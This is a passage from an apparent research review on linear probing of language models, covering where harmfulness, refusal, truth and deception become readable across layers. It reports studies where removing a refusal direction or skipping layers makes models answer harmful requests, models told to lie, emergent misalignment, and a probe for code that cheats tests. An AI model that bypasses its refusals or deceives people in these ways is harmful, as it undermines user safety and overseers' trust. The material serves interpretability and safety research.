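The neural network gained 0.1 points on the real task but could memorise almost everything. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 while barely reducing its accuracy. Layer 1 has the higher accuracy but the lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to read from layer 1, which lets a probe memorise which words are usually nouns.

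*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. Selectivity therefore measures how easily a probe can memorise words, which is only one way it can get the right answer for the wrong reason.

The original control task also doesn't carry over directly to concepts such as harmfulness, where the label belongs to a whole prompt. A probe can't predict random labels for prompts it has never seen, so the control has to preserve any shortcut the real probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a vector from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning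 succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels only among vectors from the same position. Probes trained on the real labels outperform the control by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Without a control, a flexible probe can produce a false discovery. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, a neural-network probe ranked the right object colour in its top ten answers 82–88% of the time in six models. It did at least as well with control labels in every model.

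### Which token, and whose probe?

An onset applies only to the token position where the researcher measured it. In Gemma-3-27B, Gilg and colleagues found that three positions around the end of the user's message gave nearly the same results, while averaging over the task's tokens gave worse ones.

Many prompts end with the same fixed marker, whose embedding contains nothing about the question. A probe applied to that marker before the first layer should therefore do no better than chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5. If it succeeds, the data has a leak. Ghosh and colleagues required an AUROC between 0.4 and 0.6 at this point and dropped one case that scored 0.634.

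Reusing one layer's probe at other layers can also shift the measured onset, because the probe fails where the concept has a different direction. In Gemma-3-27B, preference probes trained at about layer 26 and above point in similar directions and work on each other's layers. Probes trained at early layers are nearly at right angles to them and transfer poorly. A researcher who applied a layer-32 probe everywhere would conclude that preferences first appear about 40% of the way up the model, although a probe trained at layer 2 can partly read them.

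### Why readable need not mean used

In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides in 28 conversations about planning research. Each speaker had one of four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, but never stated it. Just before the model's next turn, probes identified its partner's level best at layer 8 of 80, with 79% accuracy. A text baseline reached 32%, and chance was 25%. By layer 40, the probes were close to chance.

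The researchers then added the difference between two levels of expertise to the stream and measured how much of it reached a probe at the last layer, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The share was 0.01 when they added it at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36. Part of this rise is expected from the test's design, because a later change passes through fewer layers. Attention can also bring back the original cues from the rest of the conversation. The effect on the model's next-token predictions is more direct evidence. Late changes replaced about a third of the five most probable next tokens, while changes at layer 8 replaced almost none.

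In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) also separated what a probe can read from what the model uses. They traced which features of Gemma 2 2B contribute to a toxicity probe and which contribute to the next token. Ablating the features that only the probe depended on cut its average output from 103 to 41 but never changed the top token. Ablating the features that only the next token depended on always changed the top token but barely affected the probe's output. The test covered only the next token, so the toxicity features could still matter later in the text.

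High prediction accuracy doesn't guarantee that steering will work. Gilg and colleagues predicted preferences more accurately in Qwen-3.5-122B than in Gemma, but in a small pilot, steering moved Qwen's choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma.

A failed ablation does not show that a concept is unused. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) removed one truth direction and found that truth was still fully readable from the remaining dimensions.

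### Which parts of a probe drive behaviour?

The truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues studied in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct shows how reading and use can differ within a single probe. With an SAE, the probe's output splits into one term per feature:

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i).$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its decoder direction. Tiwari and colleagues' two rankings use the feature's alignment with the probe, $|w \cdot d_i|$, and the answer's sensitivity to $f_i$. Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared in both rankings, though chance would give 0.02. To compare ways of choosing features, they ablated sets of 16 over five runs:

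| What they ablated | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Features the answer is most sensitive to | 5.4% | 6% |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Features chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% | 40% |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% | Not reported |

Ablating the most aligned features changed the probe's output three times as much as ablating the shared ones but flipped half as many answers. The size of the intervention doesn't explain the fewer flips, since removing the aligned features took away 13.9% of the stream's length and removing the shared ones only 5.7%.

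Alignment is a poor guide because it ignores how strongly a feature is active. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's output, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 5 adds 1.5. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a selection method to account for both alignment and strength, ablating the 16 features it selected flipped almost as many answers as removing the probe's whole direction. This set also changed the probe's output most. The study's title therefore somewhat overstates its result. Much of what this probe reads does affect the answer, but the features responsible can't be identified from the probe's weights alone.

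In a sample of 800 statements, ablating the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues take this imbalance as a sign of causal control. But the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so only 90 "False" answers could flip. The ablation flipped 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones, a much smaller difference than the raw counts suggest. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the ablation did not make the model more honest.

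The share of answers flipped peaked at 31% when 96 shared features were ablated. It fell to 10% when all 126 were ablated, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

The method failed on a second probe, which detects code written to cheat visible tests. The SAE's reconstruction kept only 26% of that probe's output. Ablating the aligned features changed about a third of the probe's classifications on the reconstruction but almost none on the real activations. Researchers need to check that an SAE preserves a probe's signal before using the SAE to explain the probe. The main result also comes from one layer of one model, so it can't show at which layer the truth signal forms.

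### What would show that a concept forms at a layer?

A good case that a concept first appears at a given layer would begin with a jump in its linear availability there, with a new probe's score rising sharply to well above the text baseline. This jump isn't enough, because attention may have copied the finished concept from another token. Probing earlier tokens one layer down can test for this.

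Removing what the layer adds should also make the concept harder to read in later layers. Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou (2026), in *From Recovery to Drop-off*, used a method that could test this, although they were studying how a concept is lost. They probed two versions of a vision-language model, one of them trained further to control a robot, for how far away objects in an image are. They set the attention or MLP outputs of three consecutive layers to zero, trained a new probe at the last layer, and repeated this for every group of three. In the robot version, removing the last three MLP outputs raised the probe's score from 0.51 to 0.58, more than removing any other group did, so those MLPs had been making distance harder to read.

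To find where a concept forms, a researcher would instead look for a fall in the score after removing a layer's output. In the five-layer example, suppose removing layer 2's output lowers the score at layer 5 from 0.95 to 0.70, while removing layer 3's lowers it only to 0.93. Layer 2 is then the better candidate. Removing layer 1's output might lower the score just as much by depriving layer 2 of its input, so the researcher also needs to check where the score jumps. If the score doesn't fall, self-repair may be hiding the layer's contribution.

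Finally, changing the concept should change the model's behaviour from the layer where the concept first appears, at least until later layers have finished using it. Gilg and colleagues found such a range of layers in Gemma-3-27B. They showed the model two tasks in one order and replaced the vector at the end of the user's message with the one from the opposite order. Up to layer 24, the replacement almost never changed which task the model chose. From layer 28 to layer 34, it changed the choice more than half the time. At layer 35 it had almost no effect, although preferences were still readable there.

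But the model probably works out its choice at the task tokens, and layers 25 to 27 are probably where that choice reaches the end of the message, not where it forms. Probes could partly read the preference at that position from layer 2, with no jump near layer 25, and steering the task tokens worked best at layer 23.

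## Where in depth do harmfulness and refusal become linearly available?

A chat model usually refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so a probe trained to detect harmfulness may instead detect that the model is about to refuse. To separate the two, researchers compare token positions and examine harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. In most models tested so far, a probe can detect harmfulness at the last token of the request by the middle layers or earlier. The refusal forms at later tokens, just before the answer, and the depth at which it forms varies much more between models.

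### One direction or two?

Most of this research builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, published by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues in 2024. They computed a *refusal direction* as the difference between two averages,

$$r = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}},$$

where each $\bar h$ is the average residual stream over many requests of one kind. They took these averages at a token of the chat template, the fixed markers around a user's message. In most models they used the last one, right before the answer begins. As Khindkar and Povarova summarise in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), models refused more when the researchers added this direction and stopped refusing harmful requests without it.

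The formula doesn't settle what $r$ stands for. Requests fall into four groups:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Usual | Rare |
| Harmless | Rare | Usual |

The averages come almost entirely from the two usual groups, so $r$ could represent harmfulness, the coming refusal or a mixture.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked at the rare cases where harmfulness and refusal don't match, such as harmful requests that the model answered. At the last token of the request, the vectors clustered by harmfulness, so these requests were close to other harmful requests. At the last template token, the vectors clustered by behaviour, and the same requests were close to the harmless ones that the model answered. The model has processed the whole request by both tokens, so missing text can't explain the difference. Zhao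 and colleagues then computed a separate *harmfulness direction* by the same kind of subtraction at the request's last token.

### Asking for the judgment in reverse

Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the two directions differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "No" or "Certainly". This reverses the usual link between harm and refusal, because a model that takes the request to be harmful has to reply "Certainly", which it normally says when it complies, while one that takes it to be harmless has to reply "No", which resembles a refusal.

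| Steering on a harmless request | Reply |
|---|---|
| None | "No" |
| Along the harmfulness direction | Tends to change to "Certainly" |
| Along the refusal direction | Generally stays "No" |

The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment, because a push towards refusing would not produce that word. The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence, because "No" is already the right reply for a harmless request and the outcome would be the same if this direction had no effect on the task.

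Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the test with mixed results. Steering along the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter version of the test that compared the harmfulness direction with a random direction of the same size.

### How early can a probe read harmfulness?

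Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained probes at every layer of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, did the same for a version of Llama-3-8B that can skip layers to save computation. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and Indian languages. Most of its MLP blocks are mixtures of experts, sets of many small networks of which only a few process each token.

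Kompella and Mahajan report a separation $d$, the distance between two group averages in standard deviations. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, this converts to

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Their $d$ of 0.95 then corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75.

| Model | Concept | Token position | Depth | AUROC | Study |
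|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight chat models | Harmfulness | Last of the request | 50–95% | At least 0.998 | Cao and colleagues |
| Eight chat models | Harmfulness | Last of the template | 50–95% | 1.000 | Cao and colleagues |
| The same models after further training | Refusal of a harmful request | Last of the template | 50–95% | 0.70–0.96 | Cao and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B with layer skipping | Harmfulness | Last of the input | 50% (layer 16) | 0.946 | Li and Harris |
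| Sarvam-30B | Refusal, read along the harmfulness direction | Where the model gives its verdict | About 50% (layer 9) | About 0.75 | Kompella and Mahajan |

Kompella and Mahajan's result of 0.75 for Sarvam-30B compares runs in which the model refused with runs in which it complied, so it measures how well the harmfulness direction predicts behaviour. They call it a weak signal of harm, but the model may represent harmfulness itself much more clearly than 0.75 suggests.

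The near-perfect scores for the eight chat models partly reflect the choice of requests. Cao and colleagues took harmful and harmless requests from different collections, which may differ in style. On collections not used to train the probes, AUROC fell to 0.83–0.96, depending on the model. When the harmless requests were written to look harmful, it fell to 0.67–0.93. The probes did just as well on pairs with identical word counts, so length does not explain their scores.

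A model can represent harmfulness without having learned to refuse. Codestral-Mamba-7B, a code model without attention, rarely refuses harmful requests. Yet *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that probes detect harm with an AUROC above 0.95 in 61 of the model's 64 layers. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 base models, which have had no chat training, with their instruction-tuned versions. Harmfulness was already readable in the base models, and instruction tuning did not systematically make it more readable.

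Weng and colleagues probed the output that each attention and MLP block adds to the residual stream. Averaged over layers, harmfulness was easier to decode from attention outputs than from MLP outputs in all 36 models, and the gap was largest in the early layers. Adding an early attention output to the stream also made harmful and harmless requests easier to separate, while adding an MLP output made little difference. The early gains probably show when attention moves information about harmfulness to the probed token, and the model may have computed that information elsewhere.

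In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), the average projection of harmful prompts on a harm direction rises steadily from layer 8 to layer 32, while that of harmless prompts stays near zero. If the projections are not rescaled for the residual stream's norm, growth of the stream could produce this rise even if evidence of harm does not accumulate. At the 4.5% growth per layer found in GPT2-XL, a component that keeps a constant share of the stream nearly triples over 24 layers.

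### What changes at the last template token

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, one should be able to change without the other. Cao and colleagues tested this on 138 versions of their eight models that had been trained further on ordinary, harmless data. Such training can weaken refusals as a side effect, and in 84 of these versions the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. They applied the original models' probes without retraining them and measured how much of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests remained, with 1 meaning no change.

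| Probe | Token position | Refusals largely kept | Refusals weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Last of the request | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Original | Last of the template | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Retrained | Last of the template | 0.95 | 0.67 |

The separation survived at the request position even in models that now answered most harmful requests. The two groups of models began to diverge at the last template token 30% to 69% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. Retraining the probes recovered only part of the loss, so the signal had partly moved to another direction and partly shrunk.

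The same pattern holds for individual requests. On a scale where 0 is the original average for harmless requests and 1 is the average for harmful ones, the harmful requests that a model answered had a median of 0.39 at the last template token, while those it still refused were at 0.62. At the request's last token, the answered ones were still at 0.95.

These results are correlational, and any further training would probably cause some change at the last template token, since the model computes the first word of its answer there. Separation also fell at this token for a probe of whether a request was long or short, to 0.72 where refusals persisted and 0.58 where they weakened. But the harmfulness probe tracked the loss of refusals much more closely.

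Cao and colleagues also argue that the probe at the template reflects the model's inclination to refuse, while the probe at the request reflects the request's content. On harmless requests that look harmful, which chat models tend to refuse, the template probe wrongly flagged 47–83% and the request probe 1–6%. However, the request probe caught 27–51% of harmful requests from new collections, compared with 97–99% for the template probe. The request probe flagged fewer requests of every kind, so part of the difference may come from where its threshold happened to fall on unfamiliar requests.

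### A harmfulness signal that fades before the output

Kompella and Mahajan studied why Sarvam-30B complies with harmful requests more readily in Indian languages than in English. A failure to represent harm in those languages is not the main reason. At layer 11, the harmfulness directions for English and the Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, although the English direction was longer. A probe for the language of the prompt was 99.6% accurate at layer 1 but only 40% accurate at layer 11.

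Kompella and Mahajan then took the average difference between runs in which the model refused and runs in which it complied. The length of this difference vector grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, the last one. At every layer, the vector was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction, with an average cosine of at most 0.10. They conclude that the model detects harm in the middle layers and writes the refusal late, along a different direction.

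The late change is less striking than its size suggests, because the residual stream has an unusually large norm at the last layer. The right angle between the harmfulness direction and the refusal difference may also reflect where each was measured, since the first comes from the prompt and the second from the verdict, and a concept could change direction between those positions. Reblitz-Richardson's measurements on GPT-OSS-20B show how much position can matter. The cosine between harmfulness and refusal was 0.98 when both directions came from the request and were computed from overlapping comparisons, and 0.16 when the refusal direction came from a later token.

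To see whether the middle-layer signal drives the late one, Kompella and Mahajan added the harmfulness direction at layer 10. They then used the logit lens to track the log-probability of refusal tokens at higher layers:

| Layer | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the addition | −6.05 | −10.60 | −17.51 | −38.39 |
| With the addition | −4.35 | −8.98 | −16.89 | −39.70 |
| Effect | +1.70 | +1.62 | +0.62 | −1.31 |

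The effect fades mostly between layers 12 and 14, with 95% of it still there at layer 12, although they describe it as decaying within about two layers. The last column is a poor guide to behaviour because a log-probability of −38 is a probability of about 2 in 100 million billion, so a refusal was not a realistic next token with or without the addition. This is possibly because Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict.

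Adding the direction again at every generated token made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had otherwise answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same size produced refusals about 13% of the time. In a separate comparison of layers, the refusal rate was 93% for additions at layer 8, 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. The signal therefore has the most influence if it is in the stream before about 60% of depth. This fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that later tokens in Llama 3.1 hardly depend on what the upper half of the layers adds.

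### What does the refusal depend on?

Harmfulness is only one of the things a model could use to decide whether to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson asked how much a refusal depends on broader moral content, using pairs of matched requests that lead to opposite moral judgments. The experiment swapped part of the activations between the two requests, limited to a few directions that carry moral content. It then measured what share of the full swap's effect this partial swap reproduced, both for the refusal signal and for the model's moral judgment. These are the results for OLMo-3-7B:

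| Moral directions swapped | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on moral judgment | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Effect on refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Swapping a single harmfulness direction had an effect of 0.33 on refusal, and the wider moral content added nothing. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's refusals depend on harmfulness and make little use of the model's other representations of right and wrong. The sample was only 42 pairs, and the confidence interval for the overall difference between judgment and refusal includes zero. About three-quarters of what drives the refusal signal lies outside the moral directions.

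In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the moral directions at layer 12 of 32 had an effect of 0.85 on refusal and 0.79 on judgment, while the harmfulness direction alone reached 0.59. The model's refusals seem to draw on moral content broadly. Qwen2.5-7B lies somewhere in between, but 19 pairs were too few to place it more exactly.

Refusals can also have separate components for different kinds of request. Besides harmful requests, Gemma-2-9B refuses or deflects questions about itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" Khindkar and Povarova found a direction for each kind at layer 20, and the two directions are about 75 degrees apart. They ablated SAE features aligned with each direction at three of the model's 42 layers and had another model rate the answers' compliance from 0 to 5. The table shows how much the rating rose for the kind of request whose features were ablated.

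| Layer | Harmful requests | Questions about itself |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | +0.05 | +0.35 |
| 20 | +0.85 | +0.20 |
| 31 | +0.75 | +0.20 |

Refusals of harmful requests therefore depend on their component from about the middle of the model, while the other component may matter earlier. Each figure comes from only 10 to 20 requests, and the +0.20 at layer 20 can't be distinguished from zero. Ablation also shows only where a component matters, and a probe might detect it much earlier.

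The harmful-request direction encodes words associated with harm as well as a judgment that the request is harmful. When Khindkar and Povarova added it at layer 20 to questions about the model itself, Gemma still refused, but words and phrases like "dangerous" and "illegal" became four times as frequent. When they activated the matching SAE features on a question about how to learn Spanish, Gemma declined to answer, calling learning Spanish "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor".

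### Readable before it reaches its final direction

In looped transformers, researchers can compare when harmfulness becomes decodable with when the refusal direction stops changing much. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, trained harmfulness probes on Ouro models after each of the four loops. They also computed a refusal direction after each loop and compared it with the final one.

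| | Ouro-1.4B | Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | Ouro-2.6B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a new probe after one loop | 0.960 | 0.967 | 0.982 |
| AUROC of a new probe after all loops | 0.982 | 0.986 | 0.989 |
| Cosine between the one-loop and final refusal directions | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| AUROC after one loop along the final refusal direction | 0.880 | 0.887 | 0.966 |

Harmfulness is almost as linearly readable after one loop as after four, so the later loops add little linearly available information about it. In the two smaller models, they mainly change the direction that represents harmfulness. A later computation that reads the final direction would therefore get a weaker signal from the early state, even though a new probe trained on that state recovers nearly all of the information.

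The AUROC falls less than the cosine alone would imply. By the formula above, an AUROC of 0.960 corresponds to a separation of about 2.5 standard deviations. If the noise were equal in all directions and the probe used the one-loop refusal direction, reading at a cosine of 0.41 would leave a separation of 1.0 and an AUROC of about 0.76, but the measured AUROC is 0.880. A low cosine between two layers therefore doesn't show that a signal has become unreadable along the old direction.

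Each loop is a pass through Ouro's entire stack, so this result doesn't show that harmfulness becomes linearly available in the lowest layers. Interventions showed that refusals depend strongly on the final direction in Ouro-1.4B but only slightly in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. The idea that a direction settles late and then drives refusal fits the smallest model best.

### Is harm recognised first and refusal decided later?

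Several of these papers describe a model recognising harm before it decides to refuse. The evidence for this order is stronger across token positions than across layers.

The clearest support across layers comes from Weng and colleagues. They used the logit lens to compare the scores $z$ of refusal words with those of compliance words,

$$\log \sum_{\text{refusal}} e^{z} - \log \sum_{\text{compliance}} e^{z},$$

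and recorded how much each block raised this difference for harmful requests beyond what it did for harmless ones. In base models, the last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the MLP blocks' positive contributions, about what an even spread would give. In the instruction-tuned versions it supplied 64%.

This measure may place refusal too late, because the logit lens doesn't detect a decision that is represented in a middle layer along a direction the output step doesn't use.

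An intervention gives better evidence that later layers contribute to refusal. Weng and colleagues copied attention outputs from a harmful request into a run on a matched harmless one, which raised the refusal score. They then restored the original outputs of selected later MLP blocks. This cancelled 64% of the rise in Llama-3.1-8B, 65% in Qwen3-8B and 82% in Gemma4-12B. In Gemma4-12B, the copied outputs increased refusals of the harmless requests from 14 to 58 out of 100, and restoring the MLP outputs reduced this to 16. But in Qwen3.5-9B the restoration cancelled only 19% of the rise, so most of the effect in that model must reach the output by another route. Restoring randomly chosen later MLP blocks in the first three models also cancelled between 30% and 74% of the rise, which suggests that the effect is spread across many layers.

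Li and Harris found that layers just above the middle can affect whether a model refuses. They tested an adaptive model that skips some layers in its upper half and gave harmful answers to 50% of the test prompts. Making it run layer 18 or 20 while it processed the prompt reduced this to 22%. Running layer 23 reduced it only to 47%, and running layer 32 made no difference. Since a probe could already detect harmfulness well at layer 16, layers 18 and 20 probably help turn that information into a refusal.

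The outcome of a single request, though, rarely depended on one layer. Skipping one later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in 6 cases and left 170 other refusals unchanged. In one case, running a layer the model had skipped turned a harmful answer into a refusal. Azizi and colleagues likewise found that refusal in ordinary transformers holds up fairly well when layers are removed. With two of its 28 layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B kept 89% of the difference between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, but only 63% of its maths accuracy.

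One explanation for this robustness is that refusal is determined early in some models. In Llama-3.1-8B, Reblitz-Richardson swapped in activations from a less harmful version of the same request. This consistently lowered the refusal signal below layer 15, but no longer did at layer 16, halfway through the model. Swapping in a more harmful version still raised the signal there. If refusal in Llama is mostly determined by the middle layers, this happens at about the depth where Li and Harris's probes read harmfulness well in a related model, which leaves little room for separate harmfulness and refusal stages.

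In OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal signal still responded as expected at the layer where Reblitz-Richardson measured the decision. GPT-OSS-20B's decision was still not fixed by the end of the prompt. It refused all 7 harmless requests when its written reasoning began with an argument that the request was harmful.

Weng and colleagues found a similar delay in six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Harmfulness remained readable throughout the written reasoning, though less clearly in the middle. The MLP blocks' combined contribution to the refusal score stayed low until the start of the answer, then jumped to a median of 16.8. In these models, refusal comes later mainly in token position.

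A fair test of whether harmfulness or refusal becomes linearly available first would use the same method for both. Researchers could collect equal numbers of harmful requests that were refused, harmful requests that were answered, harmless requests that were refused and harmless requests that were answered, so that neither label predicts the other. They could then train a probe for each concept at the same token and compare the layers at which the probes first succeed. Using probes for harmfulness but lenses or interventions for refusal favours the conclusion that harmfulness comes first, because a probe can detect a concept before the model uses it.

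## Where in depth do truth and deception become linearly available?

For simple facts, linear probes can tell true statements from false ones by the middle of a model. When the model has to calculate or count, the probes succeed only in later layers, if at all. Probes for deception tend to work best between about 45% and 70% of the way through the model. But researchers trained most of these probes on lies the model was instructed to tell, so a successful probe may have detected the instruction, the falsehood or the answer the model was about to give, rather than deception.

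### Four things a probe might detect

Suppose a model has to judge statements by answering "True" or "False", and it knows the facts.

| Statement is | Instruction | Answer | Deceiving on its own initiative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Be honest | "True" | No |
| False | Be honest | "False" | No |
| True | Lie | "False" | No |
| False | Lie | "True" | No |
| True | None | "False" | Yes |

The statement's truth and the answer always agree in the two honest runs and always differ in the two instructed lies. A probe trained on only the honest runs or only the lies can't distinguish truth from the answer, because reversing every label only reverses the probe's sign.

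Training one probe on all four instructed runs separates the two. The answer then depends on both whether the statement is true and whether the model was told to lie, just as "$a$ equals $b$" depended on both $a$ and $b$ in the worked example at the start. A linear probe can't read the answer until some layer has combined those two facts.

### Truth and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers to recognise true statements from a model's activations. Marks and Tegmark (2023) note in *The Geometry of Truth* that these classifiers failed on statements containing "not". In the LLaMA-2 models they studied, true and false statements separated quickly in the early-to-middle layers, but this happened later when two statements were joined by "and". In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was at first opposite to the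 direction for their negations, then at right angles to it a few layers later, and aligned with it in still later layers.

One possible reason is that early layers represent whether a city and a country belong together. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both pair a city with its own country, but only the first is true.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tracked this change across all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on plain city statements were almost perfect on those statements from layer 4. But from layer 4 to layer 10, their AUROC on negated statements was near 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

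They also measured how much of the truth-related variation lies along a direction that reverses with "not" and along one that doesn't. At layer 7, the direction that reverses accounted for about 38% and the other for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the direction unaffected by "not" had the larger share. So although the probe passes any reasonable threshold at 13% of depth, truth itself seems to become linearly available only after about 30%.

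Truth becomes linearly readable in later layers when the model has to work it out. For equations such as "37 + 15 = 52", a probe reached an AUROC of only about 0.65 at layer 12, but true and false equations were clearly separated by layer 25. Equations with two or three operations were still largely mixed at layer 25. Statements about how many of five cities are in a given country also became readable late. Poulis and colleagues didn't test whether the model could judge these harder statements correctly, so poor probe performance may mean that the model can't judge them correctly. The harder statements are also longer.

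The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the simple factual statements, the truth directions in the early and middle layers were nearly perpendicular to those found without the question. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares truth directions with and without added context. In its LLaMA and Mistral models, the two directions were nearly perpendicular in the early layers and closest near layer 15, but never coincided.

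Further training can have a similar effect. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examines models with *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. The truth directions before and after this training had cosine similarities of 0.35 to 0.58 in three models. Training Llama 3.3 70B to adopt a persona left the similarity at 0.97. However, this was measured at layer 30 and the 0.58 for misalignment at layer 56, so depth may explain part of the difference.

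### What changes when the model is told to lie?

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to judge whether statements were true under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. Llama judged plain statements correctly 97% of the time under the honest instruction and 10% under the deceptive one. At each layer, they trained a separate probe for each instruction to predict the answer the model was supposed to give. Under all three instructions, probe accuracy peaked near layer 14 of 32 in Llama (44% of depth) and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma (50%).

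They conclude that the models encode their answer by mid-depth. But under the deceptive instruction, the intended answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that reads only the truth would score exactly the same as one that reads the answer. The peaks therefore show that either the truth or the answer is readable by then, but not which. They also don't show what the model uses. In the same task, Tiwari and colleagues found that the features most aligned with a probe are a poor guide to what changes the answer.

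Long and colleagues also used SAEs to compare the average features under honest and deceptive instructions. In Llama, these two averages diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, while the honest and neutral averages stayed close (cosine similarity above 0.95). Each average includes both true and false statements, so differences between the two kinds mostly cancel out. The divergence is therefore better evidence that these layers represent the instruction to lie than that they reverse the model's representation of truth.

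In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) computed the direction from false to true statements separately for honest and lying runs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were nearly parallel in early layers, once true and false statements had separated. They began to diverge around layer 9, passed through a right angle and were almost opposite in the late layers. The pattern held across many of the 156 wordings of the instruction to lie. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model first retrieves the fact and then rotates its representation to follow the instruction.

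A simpler explanation is that the truth stays where it is and the model adds its answer. Suppose the stream marks truth along one direction with strength $\tau$ and the answer along a perpendicular direction with strength $\alpha$. In honest runs, true statements get the answer "True", so the difference between true and false statements is $(\tau, \alpha)$. In lying runs the answers are reversed, so it is $(\tau, -\alpha)$. The cosine between the two is

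$$\frac{\tau^2 - \alpha^2}{\tau^2 + \alpha^2}.$$

| Strength of truth | Strength of answer | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | −0.8 |

The measured direction almost reverses, although the model's representation of truth hasn't changed. Training a truth probe on honest and lying runs together would distinguish the two explanations. The probe should work in the late layers if that representation is still there, and fail if the model has rotated it.

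The same reversal appeared when the model had to agree with a user's wrong opinion and when it had to describe where an object is from another person's point of view, so it is not specific to deception.

To find out what causes the reversal, Yang and colleagues replaced the outputs of selected attention heads in honest runs with their averages from lying runs. Replacing a handful of heads in the middle layers produced most of the change in the answers, and the reversal grew along with it. Replacing the same number of random heads had almost no effect. An average over many statements contains little information about any one of them, so these middle-layer heads probably carry the instruction to lie. The researchers conclude only that the reversal and the false answers have a common cause.

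In some runs, the model was told to lie but answered truthfully. These failed lies stayed close to the successful lies along the direction that separates instructions to lie from instructions to be honest, but close to the honest runs along a direction that separates successful from failed lies. The instruction and the outcome can therefore be told apart inside the model. A classifier that used each run's path through the layers along three such directions distinguished honest runs, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy, and with 77% accuracy on instructions it hadn't seen, compared with 33% by chance.

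### Arguing for the wrong answer

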